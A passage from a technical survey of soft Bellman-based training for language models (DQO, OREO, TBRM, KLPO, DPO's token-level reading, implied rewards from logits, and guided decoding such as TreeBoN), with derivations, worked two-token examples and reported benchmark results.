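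The soft Bellman equation then holds at every unfinished prefix, whatever the model's weights are. Averaging exp(Q/β) over the reference model's next token gives exp(V/β), where V is the value of the prefix, times the sum of the model's own next-token probabilities, which is 1. Training only has to make Q equal R at the end of each response, which is exactly the condition a whole-response loss enforces.

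### A value network and stored responses

DQO and a closely related method, OREO, both train a separate value network V_φ on responses collected beforehand. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, introduced OREO. They build on the path-consistency theorem of Nachum and colleagues and train both networks on the equation summed to the end of the response. With a bar over quantities that the gradient treats as constants, the two losses are

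$$\mathcal L_V=\sum_t\Big(V_\phi(s_t)+\beta\sum_{i\ge t}\bar\rho_i-R\Big)^2,\qquad \mathcal L_\pi=\sum_t\Big(V_\phi(s_t)+\beta\rho_t+\beta\sum_{i>t}\bar\rho_i-R\Big)^2$$

The first loss updates the value network, and the second updates the language model. The bars in the second loss balance the gradient across positions. Without them, the last token of a 100-token response would receive gradient from 100 squared errors, while the first token would receive it from only one.

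DQO derives the same losses from soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method that trains a policy and a value function together. It adds a parameter λ that controls how much each prefix's training label depends on the actual outcome rather than on the value network's predictions at later prefixes. At λ = 1, the label uses only the outcome, and this setting worked best. Lowering λ to 0.95 reduced the GSM8K accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model from 64.5% to 60.2%. At 0.95, the network again trains mostly on its own predictions, which make up more than 99% of the label for a prefix 100 tokens from the end.

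The methods differ in what they add to these losses. DQO multiplies each response's loss by π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), capped at e ≈ 2.718. Ji and colleagues justify this as a correction for training on responses from the reference model instead of the current one. With a perfect fit, the weights would make no difference, because the equation holds for every response, but they mattered a good deal during training. Without them in the policy loss, Gemma reached at most 58.7% on GSM8K. The weights probably help because they shrink once the model has made a wrong response unlikely, so the loss stops pushing that response down and concentrates on others.

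OREO instead adds α times the average KL divergence from the reference model at the stored prefixes, with α = 0.01. This term stabilizes training but shifts the minimizer slightly away from the tilted target, because the main loss already applies the KL penalty at the strength the target requires.

#### Results against other offline methods

Both teams tested their methods on reasoning tasks with a correct answer. Ji and colleagues sampled 20 responses per problem, and Wang and colleagues sampled 10 for their smaller model and 16 for the larger one. In the table, rejection sampling means fine-tuning on the correct responses only, while DPO trains on pairs of a correct and an incorrect response. The figures are percentages of correct answers or, for ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, percentages of completed tasks.

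| Method, model and test | Before | Rejection sampling | DPO | Soft Bellman method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 23.1 | 17.4 | 25.3 |
| DQO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 58.6 | 71.4 | 68.2 | 74.2 |
| DQO, Gemma 7B, GSM8K | 39.7 | 53.6 | 63.5 | 64.5 |
| DQO, Gemma 7B, MATH | 17.0 | 21.7 | 23.2 | 24.9 |
| OREO, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 73.5 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| OREO, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 47.5 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 52.5 |
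| OREO, DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 46.8 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 49.2 |
| OREO, MiniCPM 2B, ALFWorld, unseen rooms | 67.2 | 68.7 | 69.4 | 79.1 |

(Ji and colleagues first fine-tuned their Qwen model on long worked solutions.) The gains over the best alternative are mostly between one and three points. The gain was smaller on MATH with Gemma, where the related method DRO, which treats the whole response as one action, came within 0.4 points of DQO. It was larger on ALFWorld in unseen rooms, where OREO completed 13 more of the 134 tasks than DPO did. In rooms seen during training, OREO completed only two more of the 140 tasks than rejection sampling did.

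These comparisons show that the losses make good use of stored responses, including failures. Neither team ran PPO or GRPO as a baseline, so it is unclear how the methods compare with reinforcement learning on fresh samples. Wang and colleagues also reimplemented DQO, whose code was not public, and measured 75.1% on GSM8K and 49.4% on MATH with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, below OREO on both. Since the core losses are the same, this gap must come from the weights, the extra KL term or the tuning, but a rival team's reimplementation is weak evidence about which of these is responsible.

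#### What the value network adds

A trained value network can locate mistakes. In one example from DQO, the estimated value fell from 0.67 to 0.10 when a solution set two unequal quantities equal. Wang and colleagues used their value network for beam search over solution steps. Compared with greedy decoding, keeping seven partial solutions and generating seven next steps from each raised accuracy by 11.4% on GSM8K and 17.9% on 500 MATH problems.

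Wang and colleagues also compared the value network with the language model's own log-ratios. At a perfect fit, β times the sum of the log-ratios over a step must equal the change in value across that step. For one incorrect step, the value network's estimate fell by 0.431, while the log-ratios gave a much smaller change. On a harder problem, only the value network preferred the correct step. The two networks had therefore not converged to a common solution. Wang and colleagues suggest that the value network has an advantage because its input includes the new step, whereas the language model scores every possible next token from the same internal state.

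DQO can also use rewards for intermediate steps. Ji and colleagues gave failed responses partial credit for each early segment that led to the right answer in at least one of 20 new completions. Accuracy with greedy decoding rose by 0.5 points on GSM8K and 0.3 on MATH. The partial credit changes the total reward of failed responses, so it also changes the tilted target.

### One squared error per response

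A program can check the equation once per response instead of at every token. Define the one-step error as

$$\delta_t=V(s_t)+\beta\rho_t-V(s_{t+1})$$

with R in place of the last value. Adding these errors along the response cancels the intermediate values and leaves V(x) + βΣρ_t − R. The program can square each error and add the squares, or add the errors and square the sum. The second result equals the first plus twice the sum of the products of errors at different positions, so errors of opposite sign can cancel.

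In the two-token example, suppose that the policy is already optimal but the estimate of V(B) is 2.850 instead of 1.850. For the response BB, the errors are −1 and +1. The sum of their squares is 2, so an update may change the policy to reduce this loss. The whole-response loss is the square of their sum, which is 0, so the wrong intermediate value does not affect it.

If the whole-response error is zero for every response, then π_θ(y|x) equals π_ref(y|x) exp((R − V(x))/β), which is the tilted target. The loss therefore identifies the right policy but leaves the intermediate values undetermined. It works less well when data are limited, because each response gives it a single number that doesn't show which token earned the reward. The program can learn this only by comparing responses that share a beginning.

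#### Trajectory Bellman residual minimization

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, build a training method, TBRM, on the whole-response loss. They take the value of the prompt from the model's own logits:

$$\Big(V_\theta(x)+\beta\sum_t\rho_t-R(x,y)\Big)^2,\qquad V_\theta(x)=\beta\log\sum_a\exp\ell_\theta(x,a)$$

The method needs only one response per prompt and no value network or target copy. The gradient passes through V_θ(x) as well as the log-ratios, and Yuan and colleagues show why this matters with a small example. There are two one-token responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and the model can choose only between the logits (0, 0) and (10, 0). Take β = 0.1, a uniform reference model and equal numbers of both responses, and divide all errors by β. If the value stays fixed at its level under (0, 0), the average squared error is about 44 for (0,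 0) and 74 for the better logits (10, 0), so the model never switches. If the value changes with the policy, the error for (10, 0) is only about 0.5. A real network can change its logits gradually, so the example shows a possible failure of fixed target values rather than a typical one.

The theory covers responses from any source, but the guarantee weakens as that source differs more from the policies under consideration. Yuan and colleagues prove that this penalty depends only on how differently the source and the policy under consideration visit individual states, summed over positions. In many decision problems, this is much better than the exponential growth with length that squaring a sum might suggest. In text, the penalty can still grow exponentially, because a prefix contains its whole history and the mismatch at the last position is therefore the mismatch between complete responses.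 For example, if the optimal policy always picks a token that the data source picks half the time, the factor exceeds 2¹⁰⁰ after 100 tokens.

*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up on arithmetic problems, credits TBRM with avoiding the double-sampling problem. This problem arises when an unbiased gradient of a one-step error needs two independent samples of the next state. Ordinary text generation does not have it, because the prefix and the token determine the next prefix.

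#### Comparison with PPO and GRPO

Yuan and colleagues ran the comparison themselves. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models with each method for the same number of steps, on about 17,400 problems with whole-number answers. The averages below are calculated from their reported scores on six mathematics tests.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Average, 1.5B model | Average, 7B model | AIME 2024, 7B model |
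|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.8 | 25.8 | 10.6 |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9 | 41.9 | 25.4 |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8 | 42.9 | 24.1 |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6 | 44.1 | 28.9 |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3 | 45.4 | 30.5 |

TBRM averaged about one point higher in each matched pair, but PPO was ahead on AIME 2024 with the 7B model, and GRPO was ahead on two of the six tests with the 1.5B model. A score near 80% on 500 problems has a standard error of 1.8 points from chance alone. The savings in computation are clearer. With one response per prompt, TBRM used a third less GPU memory than PPO and ran 1.3 times as fast. It also ran 3.1 times as fast as GRPO with four responses, but scored about one point lower on average.

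Yuan and colleagues drew fresh responses from the current model at every step, so their experiments don't test the method's ability to learn from old responses, which is its main theoretical attraction. With fresh responses, training through the log-ratios amounts on average to a policy gradient, as it does with the multi-step loss of Guo and colleagues, and V_θ(x) affects only the noise. The results are therefore good evidence that a very simple on-policy method can match PPO and GRPO on these problems.

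They are also weak evidence of whether the model reached the tilted target, because β was only 0.002. If a correct answer earns 1 and the reference model succeeds 1% of the time, V(x) is about 0.99. To represent this value, v(x) at the prompt must reach about 495, far above the usual level in a pretrained model. The exact target would also make each wrong response e⁴⁹⁵ times less likely than under the reference model. A model can score well on mathematics tests long before it gets close to this target.

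Wang and colleagues found a whole-response version of OREO less accurate than the token-level version, which they attribute to the difficulty of assigning credit to individual tokens. A version that treats each solution step as one action did about as well as the token-level version, and slightly better on GSM8K. The whole-response result is compatible with TBRM's success, since OREO trained on a fixed collection with about ten responses per problem, while TBRM kept drawing new ones.

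### One response or a group

A whole-response loss needs only one soft value, V(x). When the model is trained on stored responses, an error in V(x) biases the policy, as it does in the multi-step loss of Guo and colleagues.

With several responses to the same prompt, a program can avoid learning V(x). Subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another cancels it:

$$\beta\sum_t\rho_t-\beta\sum_t\rho'_t=R(x,y)-R(x,y')$$

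Yuan and colleagues describe DPO and related methods as optimizing the difference between two whole-response errors. Both responses must share a prompt, which is inconvenient when a dataset has one scored response per prompt.

Another option is to estimate V(x) by averaging exp(R/β) over a group of responses. Yuan and colleagues give the example of Kimi k1.5, whose training used samples from the current model. But the formula requires samples from the reference model. In the earlier example with a 1% success rate, using samples from the fully tuned model would give an estimate of nearly 1 instead of 0.540.

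A group of one is useless for either purpose, as Zhang points out. The estimate from a single response is that response's own reward, which cancels R in the loss and leaves only a penalty on departing from the reference model. Subtracting the group's average error always gives zero, because the average is the response's own error. A method with one response per prompt therefore needs either a different target or another source for V(x), such as a value network or the prompt's logits.

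### Local improvement and the tilted target

Zhang's KL-Regularized Policy Optimization (KLPO) takes the second route in its token-level form. He designed it for agents that use tools, whose episodes can last minutes. By the time a response is finished, the model in training has been updated and differs from the checkpoint that generated the response. Zhang calls that checkpoint the sampler and measures the KL penalty from it instead of from a fixed reference model.

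Write μ for the sampler. Its advantage A_μ(s,a) is the expected reward if μ continues from sa, minus the expected reward if μ continues from s. The token-level target is

$$\pi^+(a\mid s)\propto\mu(a\mid s)\,e^{A_\mu(s,a)/\beta}$$

This looks like the formula for the tilted target, which exponentiates the soft advantage V(sa) − V(s). But A_μ is defined with the old policy generating the later tokens, so π⁺ is one step of policy improvement. The soft advantage is defined with the optimal policy generating them, so its formula gives the final solution directly.

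In the two-token example with β = 1, the local step is the expected-reward rule that lowered the probability of B from 0.2 to 0.121. Repeating the step, with each new policy as the next sampler, gives:

| Policy | Probability of B first | Probability of B after B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| After one local step | 0.121 | 0.858 |
| After two | 0.610 | 0.997 |
| After three | 0.969 | 0.9999 |
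| Tilted target | 0.369 | 0.858 |

The second step reverses the wrong move at the first token but overshoots the tilted target, and further steps approach the response with the highest reward. The overshoot happens because each step measures its KL penalty from the latest policy, so no penalty keeps the model near its starting point. If the program kept the original reference model and subtracted the current policy's KL penalties from its expected rewards, two rounds would produce the tilted target exactly.

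Moving the reference has a similar effect on whole-response training. SKLPO, a sequence-level version of KLPO, uses the sampler as the reference in its tilted target. Each round, if solved exactly, multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(R/β), so ten rounds with a new sampler each time have the same target as one round with β divided by ten.

For a single round with the same reference, the local step and the tilted target give the same result only if the local step's normalizing constants add up to the same total along every response. This holds for one-token responses. It also holds if the reward is a sum of separate token scores, the length is fixed and the sampler picks each token independently of the earlier ones, because then no choice affects later ones. In ordinary text, early choices affect later ones, and the two generally differ. They approach each other when β is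 large. Zhang also shows that the same regression recovers the tilted target if the sampler's advantages are replaced with optimal soft values.

### Training toward the local step

The reason to accept the local target is that training toward it needs only the final reward of one response per prompt. Write ℓ_t for the log-ratio of the trained model to the sampler at token t, and k(s) for KL(μ‖π_θ) at prefix s. Zhang's error for a token is

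$$\delta_t=\frac{A_\mu(s_t,y_t)}{\beta}-\ell_t-k(s_t)$$

The local KL divergence k replaces the unknown normalizing constant. Under the sampler, the advantage averages zero and ℓ averages −k, so the error averages zero at every prefix. This holds whatever the earlier errors were, so the product of errors at two different positions also averages zero. For this loss, squaring the summed errors therefore gives the same average as summing the squared errors, although the two differ on individual responses. The one-step errors in TBRM do not generally average zero, so for them the two losses also differ on average.

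The advantages add up to R minus the sampler's expected reward at the prompt. Zhang shows that dropping this expected reward does not change the average gradient, so neither a value network nor a group is necessary. In one version of the update, the program multiplies each token's gradient by

$$R-\beta\,\ell_t$$

after subtracting the sampler's average gradient of log π_θ at that prefix. The second term weakens the update as the model approaches the target. With R alone, this would be an ordinary policy gradient with the same subtraction.

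The proof assumes complete responses from a known sampler that were not selected by outcome. Discarding failed responses or dividing each response's loss by its length invalidates the proof, because the products of errors no longer cancel on average. If a batch mixes several samplers, the program has to compare each response with the checkpoint that generated it. Each checkpoint defines its own target, so the trained model is a compromise between these targets that depends on how old the responses are.

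Computing k(s) exactly requires the sampler's probability for every vocabulary token at every position, which is a lot to store. Zhang considers three substitutes:

- Drawing a few extra tokens from the sampler at each prefix keeps the gradient correct on average but adds noise. The extra draws have to be independent of the response. Reusing the response's own token as the only draw would make the gradient exactly zero.
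- Storing the K likeliest tokens and merging the rest underestimates k(s) by the divergence within the merged group, weighted by the sampler's probability of that group.
- Comparing only the chosen token with all the others needs no extra storage and is the least accurate.

PPO handles old responses by multiplying each update by the ratio of new to old token probabilities and clipping the ratio when it becomes extreme, which biases the gradient. KLPO uses the ratio only inside a logarithm, so it needs no clipping. Maximizing J minimizes KL(π_θ‖π*), while fitting the log-ratio by least squares minimizes the average squared logarithm of π_θ/π* over the training responses. A model that cannot represent π* can therefore learn a different policy under each objective. Zhang's comparison with PPO and GRPO is mathematical, and he lists large-scale experiments among the next steps.

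## Reading a trained model's logits as soft Q-values

The methods so far start from a reward and derive the policy. Someone who has only a trained model can treat its logits as soft Q-values and compute token rewards from them, using the same equation in reverse. The calculation is short, but interpreting the result is harder because every language model yields one, even a model with random weights.

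### Running the recursion backwards

As before, ℓ(s,a) is a logit and v(s) is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits at s. Treat βℓ(s,a) as the logit-form Q-value, so that βv(s) is the soft value, and set v to 0 at a finished response. Rearranging the soft Bellman equation gives the reward for adding token a:

$$r(s,a)=\beta\big(\ell(s,a)-\log\pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid s)-v(sa)\big)$$

Blondel and colleagues give the version with β = 1 and no reference model, where a token's reward is its logit minus the log-sum-exp of the logits one token later. For a model tuned from a reference model, this formula includes log π_ref(a|s) in the reward.

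In the two-token example with β = 1, the exact logits after B are −0.105 for A and 1.697 for B, so v(B) = 1.850. The logit of B at the prompt is 0.241. The recovered rewards are 0.241 + 1.609 − 1.850 = 0 for B as the first token and 1.697 + 2.303 = 4 for a second B, which match the example's original rewards.

Turning logits into rewards takes far less computation than turning rewards into logits. For a vocabulary of V tokens and a response of T tokens, Blondel and colleagues say the first takes on the order of VT operations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a response of 100, that is five million operations, and a program can process all positions in parallel. Turning rewards into logits takes on the order of V^T operations. A program can therefore recover the reward that a model optimizes, but it cannot feasibly solve for the optimal model of a given reward.

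### The free constant in the logits

Adding 3 to both logits after B doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so the policy stays the same. But it raises v(B) from 1.850 to 4.850, which changes the recovered rewards. The next table compares the new rewards with the original ones and with those recovered when the logits are the log-probabilities.

| Token or response | Original logits | 3 added after B | Log-probabilities as logits |
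|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0 | 0 | −0.237 |
| B first | 0 | −3 | 0.613 |
| Either token after A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A after B | 0 | 3 | −1.850 |
| B after B | 4 | 7 | 2.150 |
| Total for AA | 1 | 1 | −0.237 |
| Total for BA | 0 | 0 | −1.237 |
| Total for BB | 4 | 4 | 2.763 |

All three sets of token rewards have the same optimal policy, but they differ in whether starting with B earns a positive reward, a negative one or none. In general, adding a constant c to every logit at a prefix adds βc to the reward of each token chosen there and subtracts βc from the reward of the token that led there. At the prompt, no earlier token offsets the change, so every response's total reward increases by βc. Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of change potential-based reward shaping. Rafailov and colleagues point out in *From r to Q* that the free constant in a language model's logits serves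 as the potential.

The last column needs only probabilities. When the logits are log-probabilities, v is 0 at every prefix, and the recovered reward is

$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid s)}$$

This is the soft advantage, which papers on preference training call the implicit reward. The policy and the reference model determine it, along with the difference between the total rewards of two responses to the same prompt. That difference is 4 for BB and BA in all three columns. The two models do not determine V(s), which also can't be read from an ordinary model's logits because their overall level is arbitrary.

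If we also assume that the reward comes only at the end, we can recover the soft values up to the constant V(x). By path consistency, β times the sum of the log-ratios up to a prefix s equals V(s) − V(x). After B, this product is 1.850 − 1.237 = 0.613. Anyone who ranks partial responses by their log-ratios relies on this assumption about the reward.

### Every model is optimal for some reward

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. They prove that in text generation each token-level reward function has exactly one optimal Q-function, and each Q-function belongs to exactly one reward function. Every Q-function belongs to some reward function because the inverse recursion produces a reward from any logits. It belongs to only one because two different reward functions can't have the same Q-function. At the point closest to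 the end of the text where the two differ, all later rewards agree, so the later soft values agree too, and the Q-values must differ by exactly the difference in reward. This argument works because text never returns to an earlier prefix. Earlier results of this kind, for general decision processes, required a discount factor below 1.

The claim is correct, but it holds for any model. Even a network with random weights is optimal for a reward that favors the meaningless text it generates. Rafailov and colleagues note that the reward may not be smooth or well behaved.

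The logits alone don't determine which reward a model optimizes, because the implied reward also depends on the reference model and on β, the strength of the penalty for departing from that reference. In the two-token example, the tuned model's probabilities imply that BB is worth 3 more than AA relative to the original reference model. Relative to a uniform reference, the same probabilities imply a difference of only 0.004, because the tuned model produces the two responses almost equally often. Doubling β doubles every implied reward. If the tuned model is used as its own reference, every implied reward is zero.

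The rewards implied by an untuned model, β(ℓ(s,a) − v(sa)), add up along a response to βv(x) + β log π(y|x), regardless of the levels of the logits in between. For a fixed prompt, this total reward ranks complete responses by their probability, so it measures quality only to the extent that good responses are also likely. Tuning the model on this reward, with the model itself as the reference, produces the power distribution that Tomihari and Sato analyzed. The per-token rewards are even less informative about quality, because each one includes the arbitrary level v(sa).

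### DPO as a token-level method

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fits the implied reward to human judgments. Each training example consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y^w and a rejected response y^l. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the probability of this preference is σ(R(x,y^w) − R(x,y^l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}). With a reward difference of 1, the higher-reward response is preferred in 73% of comparisons, and with a difference of 4, in 98%.

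Rafailov and colleagues derive the DPO loss from the token-level equations. By path consistency, the reward of a response equals V(x) plus β times the sum of the log-ratios of π* to π_ref, and V(x) cancels in the difference between two responses to the same prompt. Replacing π* with the model in training and taking the negative log-likelihood of the observed preference gives the loss:

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^w_t\mid s^w_t)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y^w_t\mid s^w_t)}-\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^l_t\mid s^l_t)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y^l_t\mid s^l_t)}\Big)$$

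The original derivation of DPO treats the whole response as one action and reaches the same loss, so the token-level derivation doesn't change the gradients or the trained model. It does let us interpret each term in the sum as a soft advantage.

DPO can also find the optimal policy when the true reward is spread over the tokens. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the log-ratio form can represent every such reward, up to shaping that changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. But DPO can't discover which tokens earned the reward, because comparisons depend only on each response's total reward. A reward given in the middle of a response produces the same data as an equal reward given at the end.

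#### Where token credit comes from

For a given pair, a gradient step on the loss applies the same coefficient to every token, raising log-probabilities in the preferred response and lowering them in the rejected one. The terms for tokens in a shared beginning cancel, so comparing BB with BA has no direct effect on the first token. Only comparisons between responses that start with B and responses that start with A can show whether B was a good start.

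Many comparisons together determine the credit for each token. If the model fits the preferences among all four responses, it has the right reward differences. Its probabilities must also sum to 1, which determines V(x), and the chain rule then divides each response's total among its tokens. In real data, nearly every response is unique, and few responses to a prompt share more than their opening words. The division then depends on how the network generalizes from other prompts, which the theorem does not cover.

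The size of the log-ratios needs similar caution. If people choose BB over BA in 98% of comparisons, the best-fitting reward difference is finite, about 4. But if a pair appears only once in the dataset, the loss on it keeps falling as the difference grows, so the size of the implied rewards depends partly on when training stops.

### The experiments of 2024

Rafailov and colleagues tested their interpretation on Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, which they trained with DPO on the TL;DR dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. Models have improved greatly since then, but the experiments are still useful for seeing which parts of the theory have empirical support.

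#### Edited summaries

They examined credit assignment by inserting errors into a correct summary and computing the log-ratio of every token. In the main example, a person had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 and received an offer of $38,000 for an entry-level position. The edited summary put the offer at 250k and called the job a management position. The log-ratios were low at both errors and changed little elsewhere, even after the first error. Two further examples gave similar results, one with "busted knee" inserted into a summary about running and the other with "iPhone" inserted into a summary about cameras.

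Three hand-edited summaries are too few to measure how often the log-ratios find an error or flag a correct word, and Rafailov and colleagues call for larger studies. The errors were also obvious, because the posts directly contradicted them. Later evidence on mathematics is less favorable. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with OREO, the log-ratios gave a much weaker signal of an incorrect solution step than a separate value network did.

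#### Beam search

The second experiment used the log-ratio relation to simplify search. Suppose a program looks K tokens ahead for the continuation with the highest total of rewards, log π_ref terms and final soft value. Substituting the one-step relation gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{K}\big[r(s_t,y_t)+\beta\log\pi_{\rm ref}(y_t\mid s_t)\big]+V(s_{K+1})=V(x)+\beta\sum_{t=1}^{K}\log\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)$$

The prompt is fixed, so the best continuation is the one with the highest probability under the optimal policy. Ordinary beam search on the tuned model can then replace a search guided by a separate value network.

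In the two-token example, always taking the more likely next token selects A first and produces a response with probability 0.315. Keeping two partial responses instead of one finds BB, which has probability 0.317. This search returns the most probable response, which is not a sample from the tilted target and may not have the highest reward.

Using five beams raised win rates against human-preferred summaries by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 test prompts. The test covered three models trained with different values of β. The standard error of a win rate on 256 prompts is about three points, so the gain is probably real. Rafailov and colleagues give their settings as a temperature of 1 and a choice among the 50 most likely tokens. Part of the gain may come simply from avoiding unlikely tokens, and a comparison with greedy decoding would separate this effect from the benefit of looking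 ahead.

With more than five beams, the summaries became much longer and won less often, even though GPT-4 tends to prefer long answers. A GPT-J model that another group had tuned with PPO on the same dataset got worse beyond two beams. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to over-optimization of a learned reward. The equation above cannot fully explain it, because every additional token lowers the probability of a text, so a search for the most probable response should, if anything, favor short ones. However, common beam-search programs divide the log-probability by the length, which favors long stretches of predictable text. In one output from 20 beams, which fits this explanation, the model finished its summary and then began copying the original post word for word.

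#### Falling likelihoods

People who train with DPO often see the probability of the preferred responses fall, which looks like a malfunction. Rafailov and colleagues explain it with an identity for the average log-ratio under the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\rm ref}(\cdot\mid s)}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid s)}\Big]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\rm ref}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

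The average is zero before training and negative once the model has changed at s. Developers often build the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which makes those responses roughly typical of it, so their average log-probability should fall too. In the TL;DR runs with this kind of fine-tuning, the log-ratios of both preferred and rejected responses fell while the gap between them widened. In the runs without it, the average showed little trend and the log-ratios of the preferred responses stayed above zero.

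The two-token example shows the same thing at the exact optimum. Only BB gains probability, from 0.02 to 0.317. AA falls from 0.40 to 0.315, even though it would be preferred to BA in 73% of comparisons. A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds V(x), which is 1.237 here. AA's reward of 1 is above the reference model's average of 0.88 but below V(x).

Likelihoods can therefore fall during successful training, but a fall is not evidence of success, because the identity holds for any change to the model, including a harmful one. Rafailov and colleagues add that the lost probability goes to responses outside the data, which could cause overfitting.

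### How accurate the logits have to be

A trained network only approximates the logits that exactly match a given reward. Blondel and colleagues show that if no logit is off by more than ε at any prefix, the KL divergence between the model's distribution over responses and the exact one is at most 2Tε, in either direction. They first prove that two softmax distributions whose logits differ by at most ε have a KL divergence of at most 2ε, then sum this bound over the T positions.

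The bound is very loose for small errors. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for averages of exponentials, limits the divergence at each position to ε²/2. With ε = 0.1 and 100 tokens, the total is at most 0.5 nats, while the published bound is 20. Both bounds require the largest error over all tokens, which nobody can measure at every prefix for a real model.

The converse is false, and this matters more for reading rewards. A model can match the distribution closely and still have some logits far from their exact values. Suppose a token should have probability 10⁻⁶ at some prefix but the model gives it 10⁻⁹. This adds less than 0.00001 nats to the KL divergence of the exact distribution from the model's, but it makes the token's implied reward wrong by 6.9β. Implied rewards are therefore least reliable for tokens the model almost never produces. Gross errors, such as the wrong salary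 in the edited summary, tend to be such tokens.

#### Tests on tiny models

Blondel and colleagues observed this in networks small enough for exact calculation. One setting had a vocabulary of 8 tokens and sequences of length 4, giving 4,096 possible sequences, and the other had 4 tokens and length 8, giving 65,536. For each target distribution, they trained two kinds of transformer. One kind read a complete sequence in both directions and gave it a single score, and the other was an ordinary next-token model. The networks had 3,633 or 76,609 parameters.

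The two kinds of model reached the same minimum loss, and their losses stayed close throughout training. The recursion converted the first model's scores into the second model's centered logits when the target had a long tail of moderately likely sequences. When the target put nearly all its probability on one sequence, the KL divergence still went to zero, but the logits did not converge. Tuning with a small β produces such peaked targets.

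The experiments confirm the algebra and show that small transformers can learn both forms. They do not test generalization, because the loss summed over every possible sequence, weighted by its exact probability. A real model is trained on a tiny fraction of all possible texts.

#### What follows for planning ahead

The bijection shows why training a model only to predict the next token does not rule out planning. The exact probability of the next token already includes a sum over every continuation, weighted by how likely it is. A model that predicts rhyming couplets perfectly must therefore assign higher probability to words that can still lead to a rhyme.

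Blondel and colleagues show that, for training on example texts, the best next-token model and the best whole-sequence model among all possible functions have the same loss and the same distribution. The usual procedure, teacher forcing, trains the model to predict each token from the correct earlier ones. According to their theorem, this works as well as training on whole sequences if the model reaches the minimum loss.

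Bachmann and Nagarajan argued in 2024 that teacher forcing is too short-sighted to teach planning. The *Q♯* experiments on a star-shaped graph illustrate the problem, because GPT-2 models learned to choose the crucial first step at random. Blondel and colleagues reply that the difficulty is in reaching the minimum of the loss, and the theorem supports them, since a model at the minimum would choose the right step. The GPT-2 result is consistent with the theorem, but it shows that training can stop well short of the minimum even on a simple task. In a summary for general readers, Blondel and colleagues say that a model that predicts the next word perfectly acts as if it had planned its whole response, but the argument holds only for such a model.

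Blondel and colleagues prove that a causal transformer, which reads only earlier tokens, can approximate the required logits to any accuracy. The theorem they use requires an internal dimension that grows with the vocabulary, and it does not guarantee that a network of practical size suffices. The logits have to combine a token's immediate score with the value of everything that might follow, whereas a whole-sequence model only has to score finished text. The paper leaves open how much harder it is to approximate the logits than to score finished text, and whether letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers makes approximating them easier.

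The bijection also describes the probabilities, not how the network computes them. A network may have learned which openings tend to lead to good endings without representing any particular ending.

### Using log-ratios to guide generation

A tuned model and its reference model together provide an advantage for every token, and a program can add these advantages to a third model. If π_tuned and π_ref are small and π_base is large, it can sample from

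$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\rm base}(a\mid s)\Big(\frac{\pi_{\rm tuned}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid s)}\Big)^{\alpha}$$

Rafailov and colleagues connect this technique, proxy tuning, to decoding with a value network. The ratio raised to the power α equals exp(αA/β), where A is the soft advantage. They write the exponent as β(Q − V), which is correct only when β = 1 and Q is the reference-weighted Q. A is defined over the small model's completions, so the resulting policy is generally not the large model's optimum.

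The exponent α acts as a control for β only at the last token. In the two-token example, with the reference model as the base and α = 2, the first token is B with probability 0.578. Under the tilted target with β halved, that probability is 0.910. The two differ because a smaller β also changes how the model continues after B, and doubling the old advantages doesn't account for that change.

#### Pruning partial responses

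Best-of-N sampling (best-of-K above) would take less computation if it dropped weak candidates early. But reward models learn from complete responses, and their scores for unfinished ones can be nearly unrelated to the final reward. *TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) instead scores unfinished responses using the log-ratios of a DPO model. The sum of these log-ratios estimates V(s) − V(x), and V(x) is the same for every candidate, so the sum can be used to rank candidates by their estimated V(s).

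In the default setting, the program samples 128 partial responses from the untuned model, each a quarter of the maximum length. It keeps the 32 with the best scores, generates four continuations of each, and repeats until the responses reach full length. It then uses an ordinary reward model to choose among the 128 results. The program generates as many tokens as best-of-128.

The score that worked best is not the plain sum, however. It divides the log-ratio at position k by k, so later tokens count for less. If the log-ratios are exact value differences, rearranging the terms for a prefix of K tokens gives

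$$\beta\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\rho_k}{k}=\frac{V_K}{K}+\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{V_k}{k(k+1)}-V_0$$

where ρ_k is the log-ratio of token k, V_k is the soft value after k tokens and V_0 is V(x). This is a weighted average of all the values along the way, minus V(x). The value after the first token gets half the weight, and the values after the first three tokens get three quarters. At the first pruning of a 192-token response, the value of the current prefix, which is what the theory recommends, gets about 2%.

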